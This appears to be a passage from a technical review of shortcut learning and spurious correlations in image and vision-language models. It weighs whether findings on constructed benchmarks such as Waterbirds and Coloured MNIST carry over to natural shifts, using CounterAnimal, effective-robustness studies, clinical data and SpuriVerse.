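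For datasets without metadata, the team asked language and vision-language models to describe how the selected images differed from the training images. The descriptions for Terra Incognita included frost and motion blur, which are plausible for camera traps. Those for VLCS included "x-ray or radiographic", though the dataset consists of ordinary photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the method inconsistent and note that people may be unable to see some features that models use.

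Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on the ID data. ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images were positively correlated on every image dataset, with minimum correlations ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This suggests that the inverse pattern comes from what the other models learned in training, and it is some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. But the vision-language models may have seen these public datasets before, and they may differ so much in general ability that the more capable ones score higher on almost any images. To establish that a particular cue is responsible, researchers would have to change that cue in the selected images and check whether the predictions change.

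## Whether results on constructed shortcuts carry over to natural shift

Researchers who test a method on Waterbirds or Spawrious usually hope to learn something about ordinary photographs. That hope combines three claims, which need separate evidence:

- *The failure occurs in natural data.* Models that misjudge pasted birds also misjudge real animals in unusual places.
- *Models keep their order.* A model that copes better than another with a constructed shortcut also copes better with natural shift.
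- *Remedies carry over.* A method that raises accuracy on constructed data also raises it on natural data.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, networks may rely on backgrounds in real photographs, but GroupDRO may still not help because nobody has labeled the backgrounds.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests the first claim on unedited photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

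1. They took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear photographs by hand.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass, water or sky, and left out those that were hard to label.
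4. They ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and had it choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds, and for each of these kept the backgrounds with the highest and the lowest accuracy.

The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs in an "easy" group and 5,926 in a "hard" one. The easy background is usually the more common one. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

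| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
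| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every model did worse on the hard group. Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data had smaller gaps, but more training data alone did not reliably narrow them. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these shortcuts.

### Groups chosen by CLIP's own errors

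That last conclusion is open to objection because Wang and colleagues used CLIP's errors to choose the dataset's backgrounds. They did this to find the shortcuts that CLIP has learned, but it makes the comparison with other models unfair.

Some of the selected gaps may also be due to chance. An average class has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. At an accuracy of 60%, the difference in accuracy between two groups of this size has a standard error of 5.8 points, more than the five-point threshold. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes a chance gap even more likely. The model used for the selection does have the largest gap, at 30.2 points, compared with 22 to 24 points for the same network trained on other data.

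ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, is a precedent. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. For better models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They conclude that filtering by a model's errors can produce test sets that are hard only for a particular kind of model. The effect should be weaker in CounterAnimal, where photographs were selected by background instead of individually.

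ImageNet models have another advantage because they trained on exactly the 1,000 classes the answers come from. Even so, their lead over the best CLIP models is small at equal accuracy on the easy group. In the table, the two ViT-B/16 models differ by 4.4 points on the hard group, and ConvNeXt-L leads the CLIP ViT-L/14 by 1.6.

The objection doesn't explain the failure itself, because the ImageNet models lost 8 to 20 points even though they were not used in the selection.

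### How much of the gap comes from the background

The hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than the background. Accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees, one of the largest gaps. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the background. They used a segmentation program to divide each picture into objects, turned everything except one object grey, cropped the picture to that object, and gave it to CLIP. They chose either the object on which a group of CLIP models was most certain or the one that gave the correct label the highest probability. The second rule requires knowing the correct label, so it shows what is possible rather than what a user could achieve.

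| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | CounterAnimal, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 83.6% | 87.2% | 15.0 points |
| One object, chosen by certainty | 86.8% | 95.2% | 8.8 points |
| One object, chosen with the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 8.5 points |

When CLIP was given the right object, it made almost no errors on the composites, but more than half of the CounterAnimal gap remained. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be harder regardless of background, by about 8 to 10 points. They also cite a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input, which reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because that model still receives the background.

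*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports an even smaller effect. Giving CLIP only the foreground raised its accuracy on Spawrious from 85.8% to 91.1%, but on CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds only from 68.0% to 68.4%. Accuracy on the common backgrounds fell by 1.9 points, so the gap between common and uncommon backgrounds narrowed from 15.5 to 13.2 points. The animals may not have been fully separated from their backgrounds, since CLIP still recognised 53.0% of those on uncommon backgrounds from the background images alone, which probably retained the animal's outline or parts of its body.

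Changing only the background of a natural photograph avoids comparing different animals, so a loss of accuracy can't come from differences in their pose or distance. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds random noise to the regions that contain a known spurious feature. On photographs of loggerhead turtles, noise in the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1% and a CLIP model's from 84.6% to 30.8%. However, this is a single class, chosen as an illustration, and noise can disturb a network in ways other than hiding a cue.

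The failure therefore does occur in natural photographs. But CounterAnimal's gap is a poor measure of how large the failure is, because perhaps less than half of the gap comes from the background.

### Whether models keep their order

Taori and colleagues carried out a large test of the second claim for a different kind of artificial change. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including many that used special training to resist noise or altered images. More accurate models usually do better on any test set, so they measured *effective robustness*, the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

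$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the trend line through models without special training. A model on the line has zero effective robustness.

They then compared effective robustness on artificial changes with that on ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNet-V2. No single artificial change predicted robustness on all the natural shifts. Some, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than others, but training on blurred or brightened images brought no substantial gain on new datasets.

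Models trained against adversarial attacks were the one partial exception. Their predictions on neighbouring video frames were more consistent than expected from their ordinary accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset. But they were less accurate overall, and on the changed frames they scored an average of 8.5 points below comparable models without this training.

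These results apply to shortcuts only by analogy. Fog makes an object harder to see but doesn't suggest a different class, whereas a lake behind a landbird suggests a waterbird. ImageNet-V2 wasn't designed to reverse a correlation either. The closest case in the study is a test set of restyled images, which removes the textures that usually go with each class. Taori and colleagues also tested no models trained with GroupDRO or similar methods, because they knew of none for ImageNet.

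Evidence about shortcuts themselves is mixed. ImageNet models beat comparable CLIP models on CounterAnimal, but *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite in a test with other spurious features. The test measures how well a model separates pictures of a class from pictures that contain only something associated with the class. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, although it did much worse when class names were ambiguous or the image contained writing. CLIP also lost less accuracy than the ResNet-50 in the turtle example. Which family looks more robust evidently depends on how researchers choose the shortcuts. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones in both studies.

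Models are more consistent in where they fail. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the photographs in each class by how strongly they show common spurious cues, then compares accuracy on the two ends of the ranking. Across 89 models, the gaps in each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so a class with a large gap for one model tends to have a large gap for others. As with CounterAnimal, this could be because the models share a shortcut or because the unusual photographs are harder for all of them.

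### Correlations added to clinical data

For the third claim, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, on both unmodified data and data with an added correlation. They used two sources:

- Intensive-care records of 30,680 patients, from which a model predicts death in hospital. The training and test patients come from different regions of the United States.
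- Chest X-rays from four public collections. Two American collections serve for training, a third for validation, and a collection from outside the United States for testing.

The score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

In one experiment, the team added an entry to each patient's record by copying the outcome and flipping it with a certain probability. The average flip rate in training varied from 10%, a very strong correlation, to 50%, almost no correlation. For the test patients the rate was 90%, so the entry usually gave the wrong outcome. The entry closely resembles the colour in Coloured MNIST.

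| Average flip rate in training | ERM | Best other method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.007 |

Only the gain at 10% is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and even there the best method did worse than guessing. ERM scored 0.879 on the same task without the added entry, so the methods recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the shortcut. Taking the best of seven methods also slightly overstates their performance.

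These gains were on patient records, not images. On the unmodified X-rays, no method consistently beat ERM. CORAL scored 0.756 on pneumonia and ERM 0.718, but ERM's scores had a standard deviation of 0.053. When models predicted eight conditions together, CORAL scored 0.855 and ERM 0.862.

Zhang and colleagues then created a shortcut without editing the X-rays, by dropping images until pneumonia was much more common among men than women in the training set, for instance 20% against 2% in one collection, and equally common in both sexes in the test set. ERM's score fell to 0.640, though the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. CORAL, again the best of the other methods, scored 0.653, but its lead over ERM was well within the noise. A strong result on Coloured MNIST would have been a poor guide to performance on any of these X-ray tasks.

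### Real errors and generated training examples

SpuriVerse provides more encouraging evidence about remedies, for models that answer questions about pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from real errors instead of choosing a shortcut in advance:

1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly in four existing benchmarks.
2. They had GPT-4o suggest which errors were due to spurious correlations and people check its suggestions, which left 194.
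3. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. One question, for example, concerns the weather in a sunny scene that contains an umbrella.
4. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 questions about real pictures, each with its own correlation. The best of 15 models from that period answered 37.9% correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

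The low scores are unsurprising, because selecting questions that GPT-4o got wrong favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. The check with generated pictures is also lenient. A model that is right half the time, with or without the feature, has a 13% chance of showing a drop of at least 30 points on ten pictures with the feature and ten without. With three independent models, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about a third. The set also includes errors such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, which come from resemblance rather than from a cue outside the object.

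Yang and colleagues next fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested both on others. The table gives their accuracy on real pictures.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen shortcuts, Llama 3.2 | Unseen shortcuts, Qwen 2.5 | Ordinary questions, Llama 3.2 | Ordinary questions, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
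| Real shortcut pictures | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated shortcut pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated shortcut pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures greatly improved scores on real pictures with correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data. The test has only about 25 questions, so each is worth about four points, but gains of around 40 points are far too large to be chance. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions helped much less, so extra practice with the question format can't explain the result.

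Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene. The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions is also consistent with the models having learned to reject obvious answers, which could improve their results because the obvious answer is wrong in every shortcut question. Questions in which the umbrella is present and it really is raining would distinguish the two explanations. A prompt that warned the models about spurious features gave smaller gains, of 14 to 26 points, but changed accuracy on ordinary questions by at most about two points.

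### The same method on both kinds of data

CORAL has been tested on several datasets, though with different networks and tuning. It beat ERM by about seven points on Spawrious, where the shortcut is constructed, but had no clear advantage on X-rays. Zhang and colleagues note that both CORAL and IRM scored more than ten points below ERM on Camelyon17 in the WILDS experiments. Success on a constructed shortcut therefore doesn't seem to guarantee even a small gain elsewhere.

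The best method can also differ between datasets. Bell and colleagues found that ReWeight did best on the pasted birds of Citybirds, but CBLoss did best on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. The two datasets have almost the same $K$, which is the paper's measure of how much harder the shortcut makes a task.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* goes directly from synthetic training pictures to CounterAnimal. Each task uses two similar birds, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, each shown on only one background in training. Most test images reverse the pairing. The photographs are natural, but the researchers created the 100% correlation between bird and background. The gains therefore show that a method can carry over to natural images, but not that it works on a naturally occurring correlation.

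There is therefore little direct evidence on the third claim. The masking experiments and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* each test one approach on both constructed and natural pictures. Neither tests established methods such as GroupDRO and DFR on both Waterbirds and a natural shift with a known shortcut. In medical imaging, SpurBreast would suit such a comparison because its scans are unedited, but Won and colleagues tested only ordinary training on it.

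### What could break the transfer

Correlation strength is one likely reason for the mixed results. The correlation is usually very strong in constructed datasets, but the patient records suggest that methods can gain much less when it is moderate, because ERM then relies less on the cue. In a natural collection, the strength may be unknown.

Results also depend on how easily a model can detect the cue. In another experiment on the patient records, Zhang and colleagues created a correlation between sex and death by dropping patients from the data. ERM scored 0.766 when the records omitted the patient's sex and 0.652 when they included it, although the correlation was the same. Builders of constructed datasets usually choose cues that are easy to see, such as red digits or a forest. The scanner's field strength in SpurBreast is a natural cue that people cannot see but a network can use just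 as easily.

Natural photographs also contain more cues at once than constructed images do. A method that makes a network ignore trees may not help it recognise a perched vulture. The UrbanCars results show that removing one cue can lower accuracy on images where another cue is misleading. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) isolates the background by placing objects from 33 classes on the same set of generated backgrounds. This makes the cause of an error clearer, but it replaces natural scenes with constructed ones.

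Many methods need group labels, which natural collections rarely have. Wang and colleagues labelled CounterAnimal's backgrounds by hand, but nobody could do this for the billions of pictures used to train a large CLIP model. Labels or suitable validation data can matter more than the method. With the strongest correlation in the patient records, choosing the model on a validation region where the added entry was uninformative raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678. Switching to the best other method had raised it by only 0.095. The experimenters could supply such a region because they had created the shortcut and knew how to weaken it.

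Finally, pretraining can introduce shortcuts before anyone applies a remedy. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified linear version of CLIP in which each image has a core signal of strength 1 and a background signal of strength $\mu$. The background matches the class in a share $p$ of the training images, and the two signals have variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. If $p$ is close to 1 and the background is strong enough, the error rate on images with a misleading background is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

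$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

With $\mu = 2$, $p = 1$, $\sigma_c = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\kappa$ is $-0.4$ and the error rate is at least 66%. Matching images to captions therefore doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts. But the proof assumes a nearly perfect correlation, which may be much stronger than the correlations in web photographs.

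ColoredCOCO is a constructed dataset with nine object classes, each tied to a background colour in 80% of the training images. Fine-tuning CLIP on it with CLIP's own caption-matching objective made the model no more robust than fine-tuning with ERM, even when the captions named the background colour. This agrees with the result on CounterAnimal's natural photographs, although CounterAnimal tests what CLIP learned in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning.
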